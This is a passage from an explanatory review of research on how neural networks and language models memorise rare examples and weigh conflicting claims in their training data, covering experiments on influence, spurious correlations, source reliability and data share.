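They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most about 2% of the training set. Accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% overall, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 affected test images. The drop on those images accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost overall. Memorising the removed training images therefore helped with a few similar test images and had almost no effect on the rest, as expected if each training image represents a small subpopulation.

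Some of this benefit comes from how the datasets were put together. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. A network that recognises a test image because it trained on almost the same picture hasn't learned much about a rare kind of object. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were separate photographs that looked very similar.

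Most memorised images also had no large measured effect on any test image. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, and at most 1,015 of them, or 5.6%, belong to one of the pairs. Some of the others may have had effects too small to count, or may have helped with images outside the 10,000-image test set. Even so, the result resembles the example with 684 once-seen cases, in which the learner has to memorise many useless examples to get the useful ones.

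### The same test on text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three language tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and sorting questions and answers by topic (Yahoo! Answers). For each task, they trained the last layers of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on 7,000 to 10,000 examples.

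On all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. On SST-2, removing the top 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The memorised examples were also unusual. Positive phrases made up 35.8% of the phrases in the most memorised tenth of negative reviews, compared with 23.2% in negative reviews overall and 14.9% in the least memorised tenth. One highly memorised SNLI example depended on the fact that an iPod is an mp3 player, and that pair of terms appeared only once in the training data.

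Zheng and Jiang estimated memorisation with influence functions rather than by retraining. Influence functions use the slope and curvature of the loss at the end of training to estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly less. Usynin and colleagues report that this method has been substantially criticised because deep networks violate its mathematical assumptions and its estimates often agree poorly with the effect of removing an example. This weakens the claim that the scores measure memorisation. The accuracy losses avoid this problem because Zheng and Jiang measured them by retraining the model five times. Those losses show that the scores pick out unusually valuable examples, even if it's unclear exactly what the scores measure.

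Those examples may be valuable because they are difficult rather than because they are rare. Negative reviews that start with praise are hard to classify, but a dataset could contain hundreds of them. The tasks are also much simpler than pretraining a large language model, since the model chooses among a few labels instead of continuing a text. The results extend the theory to text classification, but they don't measure how much a fact stated in a single document contributes to a large model.

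### Combining rare items in new cases

In Feldman's account, a memorised example helps a model with new examples of the same kind. Zhou, Ma and Ge argue in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) that it can also help with cases unlike anything in the training data, if the model can combine several things it has memorised.

They prove this for a linear model, in which each example contains a few features and its value is the sum of the features' values plus some noise. Common features appear together in many examples, which is enough to determine their values. A rare feature usually appears with common ones only, so the model can find its value by subtraction. Suppose two common features are worth 2 and 3, and an example containing both and a rare feature has a value of 12. The rare feature must then be worth 7. If another example likewise shows that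 a second rare feature is worth 4, the model can predict that the two together add 11, even though no training example contains both.

Zhou and colleagues then tried a similar task with neural networks. Each training example consisted of three images of digits, and the network had to predict their sum. They also took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, gave each one a value from 0 to 9, and put each into exactly one training example. The test examples contained two of these ten images together, which no training example did.

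They trained the networks with and without strong weight decay, which penalises large parameter values. Three of the designs processed each image separately before combining the results. The fourth mixed the three images from the first layer onwards.

| Network design | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate images, outputs added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate images, linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
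| Separate images, two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Images mixed from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, the networks that processed images separately fitted the training data almost perfectly and did well on the new combinations. With weight decay, their training loss was still low, at 0.05 or less, but their test loss was about 5 to 16 times higher. The network that mixed the images also fitted its training data, but it failed on the new combinations with or without weight decay. Memorising the characters therefore wasn't enough without a design that could combine them.

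The experiment is limited evidence about rare items in general, because the test used the same ten character images as the training data. The networks had to recombine these images but never had to recognise a new drawing of the same character. Weight decay this strong also has effects besides reducing memorisation, so reduced memorisation may not be the only reason for the higher test loss. Combining memorised items can also spread errors. If noise had changed the value of 12 to 16, the model would assign the rare feature a value of 11 instead of 7, and its predictions for every combination with that feature would be 4 too high. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation can do harm when rare features have the wrong labels or occur alongside others only by coincidence.

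### Rare and correct, or rare and wrong

The main objection to memorising rare examples is that a network memorises mistakes as readily as useful exceptions. The memorisation score can't separate the two because it measures only self-influence, the effect of an example on the model's prediction for that same example.

Rare, correctly labelled examples differ from mislabelled ones in their effect on other examples, which Usynin and colleagues call cross-influence. Training on a correctly labelled photograph of an unusual bird should improve predictions for similar birds, while training on a mislabelled photograph should improve nothing or make some predictions worse. Measuring this requires test examples with trusted labels. If the test set contains the same mistake as the training set, a mislabelled example will appear to help. Researchers therefore can't work out cross-influence from the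 training examples alone, and the training loss doesn't include it.

Feldman and Zhang counted only pairs with a positive effect within a class, so their count doesn't show how often memorised images do harm. Their removal experiments measure both harm and benefit, but only on test images similar to the training data.

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, looked for harm that such a test would miss. A spurious correlation is a link in the data between a label and an irrelevant feature, as when most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background. The researchers added an irrelevant visual pattern to a few training images from one class and trained networks on the altered data. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often it raised the network's probability for that class by more than 0.1.

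The strongest pattern was a fixed layer of random noise over the whole image. One to three altered images in a dataset of 50,000 or 60,000 were enough for it to have a clear effect. Small patterns in one place generally had weaker effects. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. On MNIST, for example, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the networks, including those trained on thousands of altered images. Accuracy on test images with the pattern added began to fall further at around 10 to 100 altered training images.

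Yang and colleagues also tested natural patterns, using photographs of objects in settings such as grass, water or autumn scenery. They removed every image with one setting from the training data, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten images (less than 0.02% of the training data) made the network assign that object's label to significantly more test images of other things in the same setting.

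Every training image with the pattern had the same label, so the pattern predicted the label perfectly and nothing in these networks' data contradicted the link. Only someone who knew what the images showed could tell that it was accidental. The noise pattern was also artificially strong, and even networks that had never trained on it made more mistakes when it appeared. The natural settings are therefore better evidence about ordinary data, although ten images had no significant effect in four of the nine trials.

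### How far the theory answers the objection

Under the long-tail theory, memorising every once-seen example is the best policy when the learner can't tell which ones are useful, even if some are not. Feldman extends the theorem to data with wrong labels by multiplying the added error from not fitting a once-seen example by a confidence margin, which is the probability that the example's label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. As long as the margin is above zero, a model that doesn't fit the label does worse on average than one that does.

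If errors are random, as in the noise model of Li and colleagues, labels can be very unreliable before the margin disappears. With ten classes and 80% of labels drawn at random, a label is correct with probability 0.28 and each of the nine alternatives has probability 0.08, so the margin is 0.2. Memorising a label seen once is still worthwhile, because it is right 28% of the time, compared with 10% for a guess. But the benefit is only a fifth of what it would be with perfect labels, and the model will be wrong about 72% of the subpopulations whose labels it has memorised.

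Systematic mistakes can remove the margin. If most people mislabel a rare breed of dog as a wolf, the label on a photograph of that breed that appears once in the training data is probably wrong, and the theorem no longer implies that leaving it unfitted increases error. Feldman expects the margin to be large on standard benchmarks, where few labels are wrong, but that doesn't show how large it would be for statements that appear once on the web.

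Spurious correlations are a different problem, because the labels in those experiments were correct. In Feldman's model, memorising an outlier does almost no harm because it affects only the outlier's own subpopulation, which is too rare to matter. The networks Yang and colleagues trained learned a pattern that also changed their predictions for images of other classes. Ordinary test results barely changed because the pattern was as rare in the test as in training, but the harm appears when the pattern becomes common. The benefit Zhou and colleagues found also appeared on a test in which items seen once in training had become common. A change in what people use a model for can therefore increase both the value of its rare correct memories and the damage from its rare wrong ones.

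Regularisation doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues found that a suitable amount of weight decay weakened the spurious correlations but didn't eliminate them, with little loss of accuracy. They argue from a linear model that weight decay suppresses features that appear in only a few examples. That would affect useful rare features too, and in the experiment with handwritten characters, stronger weight decay was associated with much worse results on items that had appeared once. The two experiments used different tasks and strengths of weight decay, so some intermediate setting might preserve more of the benefit, but a penalty that depends on rarity can't directly separate correct examples from wrong ones.

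The theory also justifies memorisation mainly for examples that nothing else in the data contradicts. Feldman notes that if a mislabelled example belongs to a subpopulation with many other examples, the learner can infer the correct label from those, so memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and may be harmful. For text, the theory supports learning a fact from one document when no other document covers it, but it gives no reason to prefer one document over ninety that disagree with it.

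## The view that consistency and source decide between conflicting claims

According to a third view, training gives a model some of a careful reader's ability to judge conflicting claims by who made them and whether the same source's other claims hold up. Documents contain clues to their reliability, such as their style, their named source and their other claims, and a model that uses those clues predicts text better than one that only counts how often each claim appears. False claims that follow no pattern may also be harder to learn than correct ones. In either case, a claim's weight would depend on more than its frequency.

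### Falsehoods that cluster in documents

In ordinary text, true statements may tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For instance, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict the second.

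Their corpus evidence comes from MAVEN-FACT, a collection of news articles in which annotators labelled each event by whether it happened. Among 71,274 event mentions labelled with certainty, 2.09% were labelled "false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure is 0.090%, so if one event in an article is false, another event in it has about a 4.3% chance of being false, roughly twice the overall rate.

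This only loosely supports the hypothesis, because the labels describe events rather than the article's accuracy. An accurate report that planned talks didn't take place contains a "false" event, and a report on a cancelled summit may contain several. The clustering of such events in the figures therefore doesn't show that misinformation clusters.

### How tracking reliability lowers the loss

Ravfogel and colleagues used artificial data to work out what a model would gain from tracking reliability. Each training example consists of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are picked at random from a long list.

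A model that ignores the first attribute can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over the list. A model that checks the first attribute can tell which kind of example it is reading. It can then be almost certain of the correct second attribute in one case and spread its probability evenly in the other. For a very long list, this lowers the average loss on the second attribute by

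H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The saving is largest, at about 0.69, when half of the examples are correct. It falls to about 0.056 when 99% are correct, so tracking reliability helps a model much less when nearly all of the corpus is reliable.

To see whether a network would learn to do this, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer (a very small version of the architecture behind current language models) on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but at that point it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even when the first attribute was wrong. A simple linear classifier could tell true from false examples by the network's internal state only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the correct second attribute after a wrong first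 one.

Memorisation comes first because the network detects an error by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. If the two match, their contributions to the internal vector largely cancel, leaving it shorter. Normalisation then rescales the vector to a fixed length, which amplifies the prediction for the next attribute. If the two differ, less cancels and the prediction is flatter. Small transformers with two to nine layers went through the same two phases when Ravfogel and colleagues trained them on short factual sentences.

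They also tested Llama 3, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after false sentences than after true ones. Shifting the model's internal state in the direction that separates true sentences from false ones raised the probability again. These results fit the hypothesis, although the researchers don't claim that large models use the same mechanism as the one-layer network.

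In the artificial data, the "correct" attribute is the one that most often accompanies the subject, so a network of this kind would treat a rare truth as an error and give less weight to the rest of the document. Tracking reliability also makes the model better at predicting falsehoods in documents that are full of them, so the answer a user gets may depend on which kind of document the question resembles.

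### A preference for formal and well-spelled text

Style is one of the more obvious clues to reliability. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style affects which of two conflicting claims a model adopts. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two incompatible sets of facts, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, majors and employers. One set appeared in five texts of one style, such as newspaper reports, and the other in five texts of another, such as passages from novels, so the two sets were equally frequent.

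They fine-tuned, or further trained, a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on these texts. They then compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of each version. The preference score is the percentage of statements for which the first style's version was more probable, so 50% means no preference.

| Styles compared | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
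| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

When the researchers rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still preferred the newspaper version to the novel's in 64.8% of cases, so it wasn't simply favouring text that resembled the statements. Models from three other families, including two trained mainly for Chinese, also preferred newspapers to social media, with scores from 57.2% to 77.3%. Within the Pythia family, the preference grew with model size.

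These effects are modest, since a score of 60% means the informal version still won 40% of the time. The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of fact. The well-spelled version won 74.5% of the comparisons for birth dates but only 48.1% for university majors. Because the counts were equal, the scores don't show how large a majority a formal text could overcome.

### Where the preference comes from

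Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that models prefer formal text because it tends to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this with a signal that had no prior meaning for the model, they invented two sets of newspaper names, A and B, and began each biography with "According to" and one of the names.

For one group of people, the researchers added biographies that named no source and agreed with either A's version or B's. Each person in a second group had only two biographies, one from A and one from B, which contradicted each other. When the added biographies supported A and B equally, the model showed almost no preference in the second group. As support for A in the first group increased, the model increasingly preferred A's claims about the second group, although nothing else in the data supported those claims. It learned a similar preference when the only difference between the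 sources was whether an issue number was above or below 1,000.

The same method removed the model's preference for newspapers over novels when both had equal support, and reversed it when nine out of ten supporting biographies agreed with the novels. This is good evidence that agreement with other data can create and reverse such preferences during fine-tuning. It is less certain whether such agreement also created the original preferences during pretraining, because Li, Cao and colleagues ran no pretraining experiment and used only synthetic biographies.

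The test statements in this experiment named no source. To minimise the loss on the training texts, a model only has to predict A's version after A's name and B's version after B's. Those texts don't determine what it should predict when neither name appears. The model's preference in that case came from how it generalised, so the calculation that gives a minority answer exactly its share of the probability doesn't determine which version the model prefers.

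In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that a source's past reliability can also change how much a model learns from new text. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and wrote "definitions" that linked each alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags. In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions with one tag were always consistent with the questions and answers about the alias elsewhere in the data, and definitions with the other tag never were.

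In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions. It then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag, although its training loss was almost the same for both tags. The effect was small, first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, and was larger in bigger models. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with invented chatbots and conflicting news sources, where fine-tuned models learned to give the more reliable source's answer.

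A source's good record can also make a model more likely to rely on its false claims. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the link between tag and accuracy strong but imperfect, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the mostly reliable tag than on right ones with the mostly unreliable tag. When the questions asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, which is harder to explain.

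### Whether this brings frequency back

In all of these experiments, agreement with other text in the data was the only evidence of a source's reliability. Frequency therefore still matters, but indirectly, because the weight the model gives to source A's claim about one person depends on how many texts support A's claims about other people.

This still differs from counting the documents behind the disputed claim. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and the sources are independent. A source that is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1 for its answer, while one that is right 60% of the time gives odds of 1.5 to 1. Seven of the weaker sources together give odds of about 17 to 1, so the single good source should outweigh seven of them but not eight. A model that weighted sources this way would sometimes be right to favour one document over several. But the experiments with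 conflicting biographies gave the disputed claims equal counts, so they don't show whether models come close to this weighting.

Agreement with the majority is also a poor test of a source when the majority is wrong. A medical journal that corrects a popular misconception may still look reliable if it agrees with the rest of the data on everything else. But a specialist publication that mainly corrects popular mistakes would look unreliable, even if it were always right.

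In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how source and repetition affect which of two conflicting claims in a prompt a model favours. They gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional subjects, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. These results concern how models use text in the prompt, which may differ from how they weight text in training.

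### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Source and style don't distinguish right claims from wrong ones when both appear in the same kind of text. A correct claim might still have an advantage if it follows a rule and the false ones don't. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a preprint by Konstantin Krestnikov, tests this with mathematics problems. Its main datasets contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one.

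In one condition, the errors are random. A step that should give 2x + 15 might give 2x + 11, and the next problem might contain a different kind of slip. In the other, the errors are coherent because one false rule produces all the wrong answers to problems of the same type. For example, the rule might expand every a(b + c) to ab + c, which a model could learn as easily as the true rule. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on each dataset.

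The usual way to measure a model's preference is to compare the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. This overstates the preference for the right answer whenever an error can take several forms. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. The right answer is ten times as likely as any single wrong answer, but the wrong answers together also have a probability of 0.5.

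Krestnikov's measure instead adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers).

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% (the null), however many forms the errors can take. The table compares the summed share with the pairwise test, which gives the percentage of problems where the right answer beat the one wrong answer in the data.

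| Model size (parameters) | Random errors, pairwise test | Random errors, summed share | Coherent errors, summed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Against random errors, the right answer gained 9 percentage points over the null in the largest of these models. The pairwise test made this gain look about four times as large. A second dataset with a different generator gave a similar share, 59.4%, at 86 million parameters.

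Small models spread some probability over wrong answers that never occurred in training, and the summed share counts all of it against the right answer, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred wrong answers. In a related experiment whose data contained no errors, the right answers had a share of 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. On the second dataset, the advantage over random errors was already present at 12 million parameters, so the size at which it appears depends on the data.

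None of the models, whatever their size, favoured the right answer when the false answers followed a coherent rule. They gave the right solution the higher probability slightly less than 50% of the time, because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. Among problems whose right and wrong solutions had the same length, the figure was 49.3% at 86 million parameters. Results on Wikipedia text were similar. When Krestnikov replaced names consistently in half of the paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan", the models didn't favour the original versions.

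### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

Krestnikov also trained models on data with more than one random error per problem. With K wrong solutions for each right one, a model that matches the frequencies in its training data should give the right answer a share of 1/(K + 1).

| Wrong solutions per right one | Null | Share of the right answer | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
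| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 11.6 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 16.1 |

The share falls as errors are added, so frequency still matters, but the right answer stays well above its share of the data. The evidence that this difference grows is weaker. Among problems with solutions of equal length, the difference was 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 points, and each figure comes from only two training runs. Krestnikov concludes only that the preference doesn't shrink as errors are added.

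The right answer can be the most likely single answer with a share of 36.1%, because the remaining 63.9% is divided among about eight possible wrong answers. This division probably also helps explain why, when the 86-million-parameter models solved new problems by greedy decoding, those trained with one random error per problem got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors.

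When errors are coherent, the models favour the answer that is more common in the training data. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model ranked the false answer above the true one in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it did so in 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one possible false answer. These models had no tendency towards the truth strong enough to offset the false majority.

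### What makes an error easy to learn

Random and coherent errors differ in how well a model can predict them and in how many forms they take. To separate these two differences, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and changed only how the data generator chose among them. In the learnable version, the generator used one digit from the problem to look up an error in a table of ten. In other versions, the choice was random or depended on a calculation that the models never learned.

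In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the right answer's share was about 55% to 57% when the choice was random and 43% to 45% when it was learnable. The share was 48% to 49% when the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn. This suggests that a model gives a falsehood more weight when it can predict its form.

The right answer can have a share below 50% and still be more probable than the false one. In a model with 474 million parameters, the right answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the learnable rule selected. The low share may partly reflect less confidence in the right answer, since the training data for the different conditions contained different problems. Krestnikov couldn't separate this effect from a real shift towards the false rule.

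Krestnikov has since withdrawn several larger claims made in the first version of the preprint. One was that models prefer truth more strongly when the false system takes more information to describe. This was based on the right answer's win rate in the pairwise test, which rose from 47% to 79% when two false rules replaced one. But the right answer's summed share hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule had only split the probability of the wrong answers. The summed share also didn't rise in another test, which increased the number of constants in a single false rule from 1 to 64. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models actively prefer coherent errors and that they prefer truth over random errors at every model size.

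One coherent rule did lose to the truth. It added the same constant to the result of the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. Against this rule, the right answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for which properties put a false rule at a disadvantage. A false rule may do worse when it conflicts with other calculations. Adding checks that linked different kinds of problem raised the right answer's win rate from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest model, but that result comes only from the pairwise test.

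These experiments have a single author and cover formal mathematics, where a program can list every possible error. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, and those above 1 billion parameters were trained for less than half a pass through their data. Architecture may also matter, because the advantage of correct answers over random errors almost disappeared in a GPT-2 model with 413 million parameters. The main finding that carries over to natural text is that training does not automatically protect against consistent falsehoods.

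### Where conflicting facts meet inside a model

If two conflicting claims both influence training, a model might store a compromise, keep only one claim or keep both. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for the conflict inside four models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model further on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had a second biography that contradicted the first about their university or employer. They also trained a comparison model on the same data without the contradictions.

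They followed each prediction as it formed using the logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into token probabilities. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the model with conflicting data and the comparison model became more certain at the same rate until about layer 40. After that, the comparison model continued towards a single answer, while the model with conflicting data became less certain as probability moved to the competing answer. The conflict also appeared in the last few layers of the other models.

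Pham and colleagues then tried to change the answers by altering individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier in the text. For each person, they amplified the output of the heads that contributed most to one of the two answers. This switched the model to that answer in 84% to 99% of cases, so the answer it had not given was still available inside the model.

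The method worked less often with more realistic conflicts, succeeding in 48% to 78% of cases. These conflicts were based on *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a set of questions about facts that are stable, change over time or are in dispute. Pham and colleagues added the contradictions by substituting false answers in some of the texts. Fewer heads supported only one of the two answers in these cases, which may be why the models were harder to steer.

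They also looked for one mechanism that settles all such conflicts. Altering the attention heads that were important in at least half of the cases changed only 5% to 52% of answers about the invented people and 3% to 29% of the others. They suggest that separate circuits (groups of connected components) retrieve the competing facts, and that the circuit the prompt activates more strongly determines the answer. They call this inconclusive because their search was coarse and covered only attention heads.

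The same picture would explain why a model can change its answer when a question is reworded. But supplying the right document may not always help. When Marjanović and colleagues added relevant text to the prompt, models were less likely to change their answers about facts on which they already held conflicting information.

### When a rare correct claim can win

Even when most documents are wrong, the correct claim can still be the most common single answer if the errors are spread over many alternatives. Krestnikov's results with random errors suggest that a model can give the correct answer somewhat more often than its share of the training data would predict, at least when the answer follows from a rule that the model can learn from many other problems. A person's birthday doesn't follow from such a rule, so this advantage may not extend to isolated facts.

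If the wrong documents all agree, the correct minority must differ from them in some other way for the model to favour it. Ten medical journals could prevail over ninety web pages if the model has learned that journals are reliable and the question leads it to answer as a journal would. When the question has no such cue, the evidence shows only that models have modest preferences between claims that appear equally often. No experiment here shows a well-regarded source prevailing when outnumbered nine to one.

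A correct claim is at the greatest disadvantage when the false one is consistent, more common and equally respectable in form, as when a government places the same account in many newspapers. The newspapers' agreement may then make the dissenting source look unreliable on other subjects too. The model can still encode the minority claim, but a user is unlikely to see it unless the prompt or later training elicits it.

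## Whether the number of occurrences or the share of the data matters

Within a single dataset, a pattern's count and its share rise and fall together, so Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents doesn't show which one matters. To separate them, researchers have to put the same number of copies into datasets of different sizes, or train for longer on the same mixture, which raises the count without changing the share. Both kinds of experiment exist, but their results appear at first to conflict. In some, a pattern has less effect when it makes up a smaller share of the data, while in others about the same number of documents is enough to produce the effect however much other text surrounds them.

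### The same number of copies in a larger corpus

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text, to which they added passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, questions from standard tests and other short texts. They randomly assigned each text to be added 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so a difference between texts with 4 copies and texts with 64 comes from the number of copies, not from how easy the texts are. They also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the added texts, to keep the counts accurate.

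Wei and colleagues trained models of each size on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, adding the same texts to both corpora with the same number of copies of each. The added texts made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. On nearly all the tests, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. They conclude that memorisation depends on a text's share of the corpus rather than the number of copies.

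For the runs on 500 billion tokens, they also measured how well a model's loss reveals which texts it trained on. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen text they added has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text of the same kind that they left out, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
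|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A single copy had no clear effect, since an 8B model that had trained on none of these texts scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on the same comparisons. The larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one to show an effect. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the standard tests, although accuracy is a different measure.

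Share can't fully explain memorisation, because timing matters too. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, adding the texts only during one half or one quarter of the run. The counts and shares were the same in all six. The model given the texts only in the first quarter hadn't memorised them by the end of training, while the one given them only in the last quarter had memorised more than a model given them throughout. Memorisation of the texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were being added and declined afterwards.

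There is good evidence that a larger corpus weakens memorisation, since the models compared had the same size and the same added texts. It is less clear why, because a larger corpus changes several things at once. A text with 256 copies recurs about every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and about every 2 billion in the larger one, so the model has more time to forget it between copies. The additional web text also contains more patterns that compete with it for the model's capacity.

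### Shares too small to learn from

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that a model can fail to learn facts it sees thousands of times if the text containing them is too small a share of the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed web text with biographies of invented people, each containing five facts such as a birth date and an employer. The wording varied from one occurrence to the next. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether it completed the fact correctly.

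Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 320,000 people. Its accuracy stayed near zero as the biographies' share of the data rose from 10% to 25%, and began to climb steadily only above about 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps. The jumps also appear in the loss, so they don't come merely from scoring each answer as right or wrong.

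To test whether the models needed more training, Gu and colleagues extended the 70M model's training at a 20% share to 512 billion tokens. Each biography had by then appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. At a 40% share in the original run, the model was learning the biographies even though each appeared only about 400 times.

These percentages are for all the biographies together, so the threshold for an individual fact is far below 30% of the data. At the 30% threshold, a single biography made up about one millionth of the data and appeared roughly once every 107 million tokens.

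### Spending limited capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by the model's limited capacity. The model reaches the lowest average loss by filling that capacity with whatever lowers the loss most. If a fact comes up once in every million predictions, storing one bit about it lowers the average loss by a millionth of a bit. If storing one bit about a common grammatical pattern would lower the loss by two millionths, the model should store the grammar first. A small model may use up its capacity on more valuable patterns in the web text before it can store the fact.

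To make this exact, let r be the biographies' share of the data and p the probability that a particular fact comes up within them. One more bit about that fact saves rp. Let M be the model's capacity, and suppose that the loss on web text follows the usual power law, C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants. The next bit about web text then saves (1 − r)Aα/M^(α+1), which shrinks as the model grows because the most valuable patterns come first. The fact becomes worth storing when

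rp > (1 − r)Aα/M^(α+1).

For small r, the lowest frequency at which a model should learn a fact is therefore proportional to 1/M^(α+1). The change is sudden because all the biographies in the dataset are equally frequent, so they become worth storing at about the same point.

The theory assumes that the model has already reached the lowest loss its capacity allows, so the number of occurrences has no role in it. It therefore can't show that counts don't matter in an ordinary training run, which stops before reaching that loss.

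Gu and colleagues tested the formula with 10,000 biographies of unequal frequency. The threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152, close to the 1.283 they had predicted from the loss on web text. At those exponents, a model ten times larger can learn facts 14 to 19 times rarer. They then looked at real facts in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using the number of visits to a Wikipedia page to estimate how often its subject appears in training data. Larger models had lower thresholds, but how quickly the threshold fell with size differed between families. Page visits are only a rough guide to what a training set contains.

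The theory implies that a model may learn more facts if its data contain fewer of them. If the biographies' total share stays the same, removing half of them doubles the frequency of the rest. With all 1.28 million biographies, the 410M model learned almost none at shares of up to 30%. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 25%, 50% or 56.25% of the biographies, accuracy rose to 23.5%, 37.5% and 39.8% respectively. When they kept 62.5%, it dropped back to near zero. Accuracy is an average over all the people, so 23.5% suggests that the model learned most of the quarter that remained.

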